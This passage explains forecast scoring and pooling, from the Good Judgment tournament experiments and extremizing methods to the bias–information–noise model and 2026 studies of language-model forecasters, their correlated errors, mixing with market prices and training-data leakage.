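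The records also do not show what each forecaster would have predicted without outside guidance. Forecasters often see the output of computer models and statistical guidance before they make their own forecasts. If the National Weather Service's forecasters had seen the statistical forecasts, their own would partly repeat them, and pooling the two would count that information twice. A small gain from adding the human forecast could mean either that the forecasters know little that the statistics miss, or that their forecasts already combine most of what they know with most of what the statistics show. A forecaster who copied the guidance would have a good record but would add nothing to a pool that already contained it.

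Comparisons between forecasters are open to similar doubts when each chooses what to forecast. An organisation that covers only places with settled weather will have a better Brier score than one that covers mountains. Murphy's uncertainty term corrects only for differences in the base rate, and places where rain is equally frequent can still differ in how predictable it is. Scoring everyone on the same occasions, as in the 29-station study, avoids this problem but does not remove the influence of shared guidance.

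To measure that influence, researchers have to control what forecasters see. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, designed three experiments for four National Weather Service offices. One of them tested how guidance forecasts affect the forecasters' own probabilities of rain.

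## Experiments in forecasting tournaments

When a pool of weather forecasts has more resolution than its members, the members may have known different things or made different random errors. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by controlling which forecasters receive training and which may share information. A US intelligence agency paid for several years of such experiments on questions about world politics.

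### The IARPA tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups each recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities, and sent IARPA a daily pooled forecast for every open question. Questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012 and whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. IARPA avoided questions that it thought were too easy because the answer was less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

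The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the five groups. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), after two years its forecasts were so much more accurate than the others' that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran inside the tournament in its first two years, which covered 199 questions. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. About five in six were men, and almost two-thirds had postgraduate training. They received a fixed payment for taking part, whatever their accuracy.

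In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three training options with three levels of contact between forecasters. People received no training, a 45-minute course on imagining alternative futures, or a 45-minute course on probability. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Within each training group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. Team members discussed the questions, but each gave their own probability. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets.

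In the second year, the researchers kept the probability training and the teams. They also put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people they called "superforecasters", in five elite teams of 12. Because these forecasters were selected for their first-year performance, their results combine the skill they already had with whatever they gained from working together. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues standardized the scores within each question before comparing conditions.

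### Effects on the Brier score

Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts with Brier's 1950 formula, which gives twice the modern score for a question with two possible answers. The table therefore shows their second-year figures divided by two, and it covers questions that were open for at least a month.

| Condition, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
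| Individuals, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Elite teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved individuals' scores by 0.015 and teamwork by 0.035. Trained teams scored 0.055 better than untrained individuals. The elite teams scored 0.045 better than the trained teams, and forecast about as well in the first week as untrained individuals did in the last.

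Both effects also appeared in the first year. People who saw only the distribution of others' forecasts did better than those working alone but worse than teams, which suggests that discussion helped beyond letting people see each other's forecasts. Training and teamwork still helped after Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people first forecast a question and how often they revised their forecasts.

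The scores of the top 60 forecasters did not slip back in the second year, though they should have if luck had put those forecasters at the top. The elite teams also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the ordinary teams. Nobody can tell from this design how much of their lead the same people would have kept if they had worked alone.

Even large effects don't guarantee better forecasts on every question. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates over time. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 scored by untrained people working alone.

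### Effects on calibration and resolution

Mellers and colleagues also calculated the reliability and resolution terms. Training improved both terms in each year, but the evidence was much stronger for resolution (p < 0.001 each year) than for calibration (p = 0.04 and just under 0.05). Contact with other forecasters improved resolution in both years and calibration in the second. The elite teams beat trained ordinary teams on both terms. The elite forecasters answered more questions, and short records inflate both calibration error and resolution, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage in calibration and understates it in resolution.

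Moore and colleagues used a simpler measure on 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. They took the answer each forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability the forecaster gave it with how often such answers were right.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Individuals, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
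| Teams, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Teams, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mostly lowered confidence, while teamwork mostly raised the number of correct answers. On questions with two possible answers, an average gap of 4.3 points between confidence and accuracy accounts for less than 0.002 of the Brier score, so the gains from teamwork must have come from something other than narrowing that gap.

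Forecasts of 100% had the largest errors, coming true only 84% of the time. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total, so they added about 0.078 × 0.16² = 0.002 to the reliability term.

Grouping forecasts by confidence can hide one kind of miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 possible changes a 30% chance, and 20 happen, then gives another 100 a 70% chance, and 60 happen. The forecaster is 70% confident on all 200 questions and right on 140 of them, which looks like perfect calibration, but both sets of forecasts overstate the chance of change by 10 points. A later analysis of the same data showed that tournament forecasters did tend to overstate the chance of change.

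### Mixed topics

Murphy's decomposition uses a base rate, and the base rate of "yes" means little when the questions range from stock prices to civil wars. Some questions also had up to five possible answers. IARPA averaged the daily Brier scores for each question and then averaged across questions, so each daily forecast had less weight on a long-running question than on a short one.

In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman adapt the split to these conditions. They weight each forecast as IARPA did and add dummy answers with a probability of zero, so that every question has five answers. They then shuffle the answers many times, calculate the terms for each order and average them. The scores do not change, but the base rate becomes artificial. For a set of yes-or-no questions, it is close to 50% regardless of the outcomes,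 because exactly one of the two answers to each question is right.

They applied the method to four competing forecasting systems on 76 questions. The table again halves the published figures.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.304 | 0.385 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.299 | 0.385 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.385 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.277 | 0.385 | 0.176 |

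System 1 had the best resolution and the worst score. With perfect recalibration it would have scored 0.081 and beaten the other three. Any recalibration learned from 76 outcomes would do less well on new questions, and System 1's lead in resolution over System 2 is small. Systems 3 and 4 were almost equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the difference between their scores comes from resolution.

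### Extremizing the pool

The Good Judgment Project's best pooling method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and extremized the result. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives the formula that the project used to extremize a pooled probability *p*:

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

This multiplies the log odds of *p* by *a*. With *a* = 2.5, 60% becomes 73%, 70% becomes 89% and 90% becomes 99.6%.

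Baron and colleagues first attributed the improvement from extremizing the average forecast to random errors near the ends of the probability scale, which pull averages towards 50%. Those errors should not affect the median, but extremizing the median also improved its score.

Their other reason is that forecasters hedge. Someone with one strong piece of evidence knows that evidence they haven't seen may point the other way, so they state a more moderate probability. If everyone multiplies their log odds by 0.4, evidence that would justify 90% on its own leads to a forecast of 71%. This hedging is sensible and can improve a person's calibration, but the average keeps everyone's allowance for missing evidence even though other members of the group have supplied some of it. Multiplying the log odds by 1/0.4 = 2.5 undoes the hedge.

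The two reasons for extremizing can in principle be measured separately. The best *a* for the median reflects only hedging, and any further extremizing that the mean needs reflects random error. Baron and colleagues expect expert groups to hedge less, and people who knew they had all the evidence should not hedge at all. In some later data the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

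A related method averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a constant. For two forecasters at 60% and 90%, the plain average is 75%. The average of their log odds corresponds to 79%, and 1.5 times that average corresponds to 88%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter pool of this kind on 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several widely used pooling methods. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is more sceptical about extremizing, because choosing the constant gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

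Pushing the average forecast away from 50% also conflicts with the theory for calibrated forecasters, in which the average should move away from the base rate. By one estimate, only about 19% of the possible changes in the tournament data happened. An average forecast of 35% for a change should therefore be raised under the theory, but the formula with *a* = 2.5 lowers it to 18%. Lowering it can still be right when forecasters overstate the chance of change, so some of the benefit of extremizing in the tournament may have come from correcting this shared error.

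### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a model to find out why training, teams and elite teams helped. In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the chance of two heads. The base rate is 25%, so the uncertainty term is 0.1875. The table adds Murphy's terms for four forecasters.

| What the forecaster hears | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
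|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| The first toss, but believes heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.130 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.250 |
| The first toss and an unrelated one, mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.250 |

Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. It damages calibration, and recalibration can repair it. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and it gives a forecaster resolution. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, and it can damage both calibration and resolution. The forecaster in the last row knows as much about the coins as the one in the first row, but scores 0.125 worse. Recalibration would recover 0.083 of this, and the other 0.042 is lost resolution, because nobody can tell from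 a forecast of 0% whether the real toss or the unrelated one was tails.

Averaging can recover that resolution. Suppose everyone in a large crowd hears the same first toss, and each person also hears a different unrelated toss. If the first toss is tails, everyone says 0%. If it is heads, half say 0% and half say 100%, so the average is 50%. The average scores 0.125 and has three times the resolution of any member, although nobody knows anything relevant that the others do not.

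With probabilities as simple as these, the three parts are a regrouping of Yates's split of the Brier score. Information is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes, and noise is the variance of the forecasts minus that covariance. On a scale that stops at 0 and 1, however, a large bias leaves less room for noise, so the model uses an unbounded scale. It extends the Gaussian model of the theory of averaging. An event happens if the total of all the relevant evidence, *Z**, is positive, and *Z** has a variance of 1. A forecaster perceives a total *Z*, which differs from *Z** in three ways:

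- Bias is the average of *Z* minus the average of *Z**.
- Information, *I*, is the covariance of *Z* with *Z**, from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise, *s*, is the variance of *Z* minus *I*.

The forecaster then states the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − *I*)), which would be correct if there were no bias or noise. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for these errors, and nobody could estimate them.

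### What improved the individual forecasts

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to four years of Good Judgment data, using forecasts made 30 days before the outcome on yes-or-no questions about change. The table shows the reduction in Brier score attributed to each part, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score.

| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
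|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams, untrained and trained | 0.18 and 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained people, alone and in teams | 0.22 and 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained people, alone and in teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and elite teams | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Lower noise accounts for over 80% of the gain from training, about half of the gain from teamwork, and about half of the elite teams' lead. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce biases and had thought of elite forecasters as people who noticed subtle clues. They now suspect that discipline matters more than creativity. Elite forecasters still had much more information than untrained individuals, scoring 0.60 against 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the two groups were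 compared.

The scores also show how hard the questions were. Forecasting the base rate of about 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, though the forecasters didn't know that rate in advance. Thirty days ahead, both trained and untrained individuals scored worse than 0.15, so their reliability term was larger than their resolution term.

The division assumes that the evidence follows normal distributions, that everyone in a group has the same levels of bias, information and noise, and that the questions are independent of one another. Satopää and colleagues checked the last assumption and found that forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of 0.12. In simulations that broke the assumptions moderately, the model still recovered the true values fairly well. They concede that some of the estimated noise could be a systematic effect that the model misses.

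Satopää and colleagues also define noise broadly enough to include overconfidence, which Murphy's split counts as miscalibration and which recalibration could reduce. Bias, information and noise also interact, so the share of an improvement credited to each depends on the order in which they change. Suppose forecasters who say 0% or 100% at random become perfect, and their Brier score falls from 0.5 to 0. If the noise is removed first, they say 50% every time, which lowers the score by 0.25, and adding the information lowers it by another 0.25. If the information is added first, the score doesn't change, because the noise still makes the forecasts random, and removing the noise then lowers it by 0.5. Satopää and colleagues average over all the orders, which credits 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

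The model's imperfect fit is another reason for caution. Its formula gives a Brier score of about 0.245 with the estimates for untrained individuals, but their actual score in the comparison with elite forecasters was 0.19. For the elite forecasters, the formula gives 0.13, and the actual score was 0.08. One possible cause is that the researchers changed forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% to 0.01% and 99.99%, which are very far from the middle on the unbounded scale and could inflate the noise. A better fit may not change the ranking of the three parts, but the percentages are rough.

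### What improved the pooled forecasts

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues used the same model to compare ways of pooling the tournament forecasts. For untrained individuals 30 days ahead, the plain average scored about 0.05 better than the typical member. Averaging improved the score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing some information. Bias increased because averaging pulls forecasts towards 50%. A method that avoided the added bias and lost information would therefore beat the plain average by about 0.02.

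| Pooling method | Where its gain over the typical forecaster came from |
|---|---|
| Plain average of probabilities | Less noise, partly offset by more bias and less information |
| Average after dropping the extreme forecasts, or the median | Less noise, with less of the added bias |
| Average of the values Φ⁻¹(*p*) | Almost entirely less noise |
| Bayesian pool that estimates how much disagreement is noise | All three parts, about half of it less noise |
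| Prediction market | All three parts, with the largest gain in information |
| Recalibrated average of the values Φ⁻¹(*p*) | All three parts |

In the prediction markets, people traded contracts that paid $1 if an event happened, so a price of 60 cents implied a probability of 60%. The markets beat every method that did not learn from past outcomes. The Bayesian pool makes the average forecast more extreme by an amount that depends on how many forecasters there are and how much they disagree. It lowered bias more when the outcome was far off, and added more information close to the outcome, when news had reached some forecasters before others.

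Satopää and colleagues also tested methods that learn from past questions. They fitted each method to all the questions but one and scored it on the one left out, so an analyst could not choose a constant to suit the test. Some methods used only recent forecasts. Others gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who often updated their forecasts. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination of the three approaches, but at long horizons it sometimes added noise, probably by fitting accidents in the past record. Weighting people by self-rated expertise would have helped less, since Moore and colleagues found that it was not strongly related to accuracy.

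The finding that averaging works by reducing noise is partly a matter of definition. The average of the members' values Φ⁻¹(*p*) has the same mean and the same covariance with *Z** as a typical member's value. Averaging therefore cannot change the model's measures of bias and information, whatever the members know, and any gain has to appear as less noise. In Ranjan and Gneiting's simulation, averaging raised resolution although the forecasters had no noise. The model would count a similar gain from averaging the values Φ⁻¹(*p*) as a reduction in noise, because averaging shrinks variation from private knowledge as well as from error.

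The individual forecasts provide better evidence for noise. Without noise, the variance of *Z* would equal its covariance with *Z**. For untrained individuals the estimates were 1.34 and 0.32, so about three-quarters of the variation in their forecasts was unrelated to the outcome. For elite forecasters the share was about a third. Pools of ordinary forecasters surely gained a good deal by cancelling errors, so holding more information is at best part of why pools win. The markets and the Bayesian pool also gained information, so the forecasters did not all know the same things.

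The average of a large pool still needs extremizing when forecasts are noisy, because the amount of noise at which plain averaging is exactly right grows with the number of forecasters. Untrained individuals had about 3.2 times as much noise as information. If they shared half of their information and their errors were independent, averaging on this scale would be right for about seven people, and the average of a larger crowd would need extremizing.

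For the elite teams' forecasts, the differences between pooling methods were small and not statistically significant. A plain average did as well as methods that learned from past outcomes, except when the outcome was near. These forecasts contained only about half as much noise as information, so an average of 12 such forecasters would need extremizing unless they shared about 96% of what they knew. That much overlap is plausible for people who discussed each question and kept updating their forecasts. Satopää and colleagues had predicted from theory that less extremizing is needed as overlap grows.

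Satopää and colleagues also varied the overlap directly by assembling crowds of ten from the tournament data, mixing members of one team with people who had worked alone. The more members who had worked alone, the better the Bayesian pool did relative to the plain average. When nearly all came from the same team, the pool did worse than the simple average of the values Φ⁻¹(*p*), because it treated some of their random disagreement as private information.

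## Tests of AI forecasters

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, may share even more information than the members of one forecasting team, because different companies train them on much of the same text. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, as Douven recounts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). That test had only 31 questions, and its models are now several generations old. Later tests are larger, and several report calibration and resolution separately.

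### A better Brier score with less resolution

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen on 3,000 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on the prediction market Polymarket. The models received only the question, without news or market prices. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, before the Claude models' training data ended, so that data could have included the outcomes. The rest resolved after 29 June 2025. The table shows Murphy's terms for Claude Opus.

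| Questions resolved | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The score is better on the newer questions, although the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones less well. Better calibration and more lopsided outcomes made up for the loss. When about 31% of events happen instead of 37%, the uncertainty term falls by 0.018, which makes every forecaster's score look better.

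On the newer questions, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better, and the newer versions did no better than the older ones. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, not clearly better than the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which is worse.

Scores varied more between topics than between Claude models.

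| Topic | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Larger Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.171 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.192 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.143 |

The weather scores may be less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues compared the models with the base rate of the whole set, not of each topic. If one weather question in seven resolved "yes", someone who said 14% every time would score 0.122, as good as the best model. Mixing topics can also inflate the resolution measured over the whole set, as mixing places does for rain forecasts.

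### Training on different scoring rules

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 resolved news questions, using a different strictly proper scoring rule for each copy. The model produced eight forecasts per question, and training made those that scored better than the group's average more likely. They then tested the copies on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes", and fitted the bias–information–noise model. The last three columns give the contributions of bias, information and noise as percentages of the untrained model's expected Brier score.

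| Training rule | Brier score | Average calibration gap | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

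The logarithmic and Brier versions reached the same score, but the logarithmic version gained more from lower noise and the Brier version gained more from information. Proper rules penalize miscalibration differently, so the choice of rule can matter when training is short. Lower bias contributed most under every rule, so recalibrating the untrained model using past outcomes could probably have achieved much of the gain.

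Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds each. The average Brier scores were 0.1651 for the logarithmic version and 0.1662 for the Brier version, and individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the small differences between rules are unreliable. The Brier version still had more information and more noise. The extra noise matters for pooling because averaging can cancel it. In the main run, taking the median of five forecasts per question improved the Brier version's score by 0.004 and the logarithmic version's by 0.003.

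### People who learn from a miscalibrated AI

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether an AI's probabilities can teach people to give better ones. The 300 novice participants judged the chance that a white blood cell was of an immature type that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer each time. For the next 100, they saw an image-recognition network's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged cells without help. The network was right about 94% of the time, but its original probabilities were too cautious. One group of 100 saw the original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the network's yes-or-no classification.

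Only the group that saw the miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' terms hardly changed. Its resolution rose by 0.010 from 0.058, but the increase was not credibly larger than in the other groups. The researchers also recalibrated everyone's judgments and compared them using Blackwell's ordering. The judgments had become very slightly more refined, by about the same amount in all three groups.

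The participants had apparently learned to be more cautious in general, but not which cells were hard to classify. They had started out overconfident, with almost half their early answers at most 10% or at least 90%, although only about 70% of their classifications were right. Half of the cells were of the immature type, so the components imply that the successful group's Brier score improved from about 0.255, worse than always saying 50%, to about 0.223. The test took place in the same session, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasts.

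### Averaging several models

The gain from averaging the models' forecasts equals the disagreement among them. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models from four developers, all released before the test questions opened. The researchers selected 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and saved web search results every two days until shortly before each event. They later gave all four models the same saved pages. The table covers the last forecasts on the 144 questions that had resolved, for which the uncertainty term is 0.249.

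| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Average of the four | 0.219 |
| Median of the four | 0.215 |
| Half models' average, half market price | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models' average, four-fifths market price | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

The four scores average 0.225, so pooling gained only 0.006 over the typical model and nothing over the best one. In the geopolitical tournament, the plain average of untrained people's forecasts beat the typical member by about 0.05. Pooling four models that read the same pages helped about as little as taking the median of five forecasts from one model, which gained 0.007 for Turtel and colleagues' untrained model.

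Extremizing the models' average would not have made it as good as the market price. Tao and colleagues found that the average was as well calibrated as the price and spread its forecasts as widely, but had only about half the resolution. Because spread equals resolution for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, both must have been slightly miscalibrated, probably with the average a little overconfident and the price a little too cautious. The average did worse mainly because the models lacked information about individual questions.

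Other researchers have measured overlap by correlating errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people in earlier work on crowds. Li and colleagues correlated squared errors on the newer questions and found an average of 0.75 between Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors on multiple-choice questions are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

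These correlations overstate how much information forecasters share, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Two people who both forecast the base rate have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has any information about the particular event. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two calibrated forecasters with separate information each have a resolution of 0.03. The covariance of their errors is 0.25 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.19 and the variance of each is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22, so the correlation is 0.86. Weak forecasters can therefore have an error correlation of 0.8 without sharing any information. The small gain from pooling in *ForecastGym* is better evidence of overlap.

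That gain partly reflects the design, since all four models read the same pages. When Tao and colleagues sent the same queries to four search services, only about a fifth of the addresses appeared in more than one service's results, so models that search separately might differ more. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that forecasts from leading models are highly correlated, but that mixing models still helped. On questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, the best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to divide them among four models, and using a single model for all of them was never best.

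Douven's 15 models disagreed much more. They answered 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without being given any evidence. The models' scores averaged 0.342, and averaging their forecasts improved the score by 0.076, to 0.266. Most of that disagreement must have been noise, because even the averaged forecasts scored worse than always forecasting 50%.

Weights that Douven learned from past outcomes did better than a plain average. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313, a small neural network that combined the forecasts scored 0.264, and a weighted combination using logistic regression scored 0.241. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others', not to the most accurate ones, and Douven concludes that the method exploits complementary errors. But much of the gain may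 come from moving forecasts closer to 50%, because always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. One formula from Douven's analysis, which uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and cannot give a probability below 27% or above 73%, scored 0.243. The regression did add some discrimination, since in a random pair of one true and one false statement it gave the true one the higher probability 63% of the time, against 50% for the plain average.

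Letting copies of a model communicate may remove what little diversity they have. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used 100 Polymarket questions to test five ways of organizing copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Arrangement | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, analyst and forecaster in sequence | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
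| Average of three independent copies | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Debate between copies | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Discussion until the copies agree | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

Resolution was lowest in the two arrangements where copies revised their answers after seeing the others'. No difference between arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The reliability terms are even less informative, because with ten bins and 100 questions a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a reliability term of about 0.017 by chance.

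### Mixing models with market prices

A market price pools the information of everyone who trades, so a model's forecast is worth adding only if it contains something the price lacks. In *ForecastGym*, every mixture scored worse than the price alone. The published scores also show why a different weight would not have helped. With a weight of *w* on the models' average, the identity for averages becomes

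Score of the mixture = *w* × models' score + (1 − *w*) × market's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The half-and-half mixture implies that *D* is about 0.034. A small weight on the models helps only if *D* exceeds the difference between the two scores, which is 0.043.

Over all the forecasts, not just the last one for each question, the difference is 0.025 and *D* is about 0.026. The identity for combining two reports predicts that these will be nearly equal when the price already contains all the information in the models' forecasts. Because the published scores are rounded, the models could still make a small contribution. A plain mixture also misses any information that only a recalibrated combination could use.

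Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the tested models, the outcomes of cases where a model did much worse than the market, and had it classify the causes. In its classification, public information missing from the saved pages accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading. For one music album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. On standard sports bets, however, the models came within 0.004 of the market.

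*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that mixing a model's forecast with the market price improved predictions in "mention markets", where people bet on whether a particular word will come up in a company's earnings call. These contracts are unusual, so the finding may not carry over to elections or interest rates. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's agents could look up each market's price history, but none of the five arrangements beat the market's score of 0.152.

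Agents may score well merely by repeating the market price, whether they see it directly or read it in news that quotes the odds. Tao and colleagues therefore hid search results that showed a question's own price. They also left out questions with prices below 10% or above 90%. These comparisons don't measure how useful a model would be on questions that nobody trades, where its forecast might be the only one available.

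### Outcomes that leak into the test

A model can score well on past questions because the answers were in its training data. On Douven's first 208 questions, the average of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the average of ten large commercial models. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the gap shrank to 9%, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth.

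Some leakage can remain even in carefully designed tests. Li and colleagues meant their newer questions to come after the training of all four Claude models, but at least 480 of the 1,152 that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its training data ended. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other Claude models, so the leakage had little visible effect.

Web searches can leak much more. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using the search services' own filters to exclude pages published after the forecast date. The filtered results still came close to stating the answer for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service, partly because websites update old pages. Gemini scored 0.224 with the pages saved at the time and 0.080 with the leakiest filtered results, a larger improvement than training or pooling achieved in these tests.

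### When there are too few events to split a gain

Researchers can avoid leakage by testing on recent events, but there may be few of them. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could improve forecasts by reading notices from Australia's electricity market operator. The model extracted facts from each notice, such as the size of a power shortage, and a statistical model combined them with price data to forecast whether a spike would begin within 24 hours. Adding any new stage can recalibrate a forecast, so they compared the results with those of a control that had the same extra stage but no notices.

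The final test covered August to October 2026 and contained 30,720 forecasts but only five spikes, on three days.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With notices | 0.00189 | 0.00029 | 0.01706 |
| Control | 0.00194 | 0.00024 | 0.01713 |

The Brier score improved by 0.4%, with a 95% interval from 9.7% worse to 1.4% better. Lin and colleagues had decided beforehand to attribute the gain mainly to recalibration if the reliability term improved by more than resolution did. The reliability term fell by 0.0000538, which is an improvement, and resolution rose by 0.0000518, so under their rule the gain came mainly from recalibration. But the within-bin terms, which the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty leaves out, were more than ten times as large as the difference between those two changes, and a different choice of bins reversed the result.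 Lin and colleagues concluded that the data could not separate recalibration from resolution.

The earlier data, from 2022 to 2024, had over 51,000 forecasts of whether a spike would follow within 24 hours. The notices raised resolution from 0.0158 to 0.0177, which suggests that they added information, but worsened the reliability term from 0.0004 to 0.0008. Fixed rules that searched the notices for standard phrases and figures improved the score by 1.5%, compared with 1.7% for the language model.
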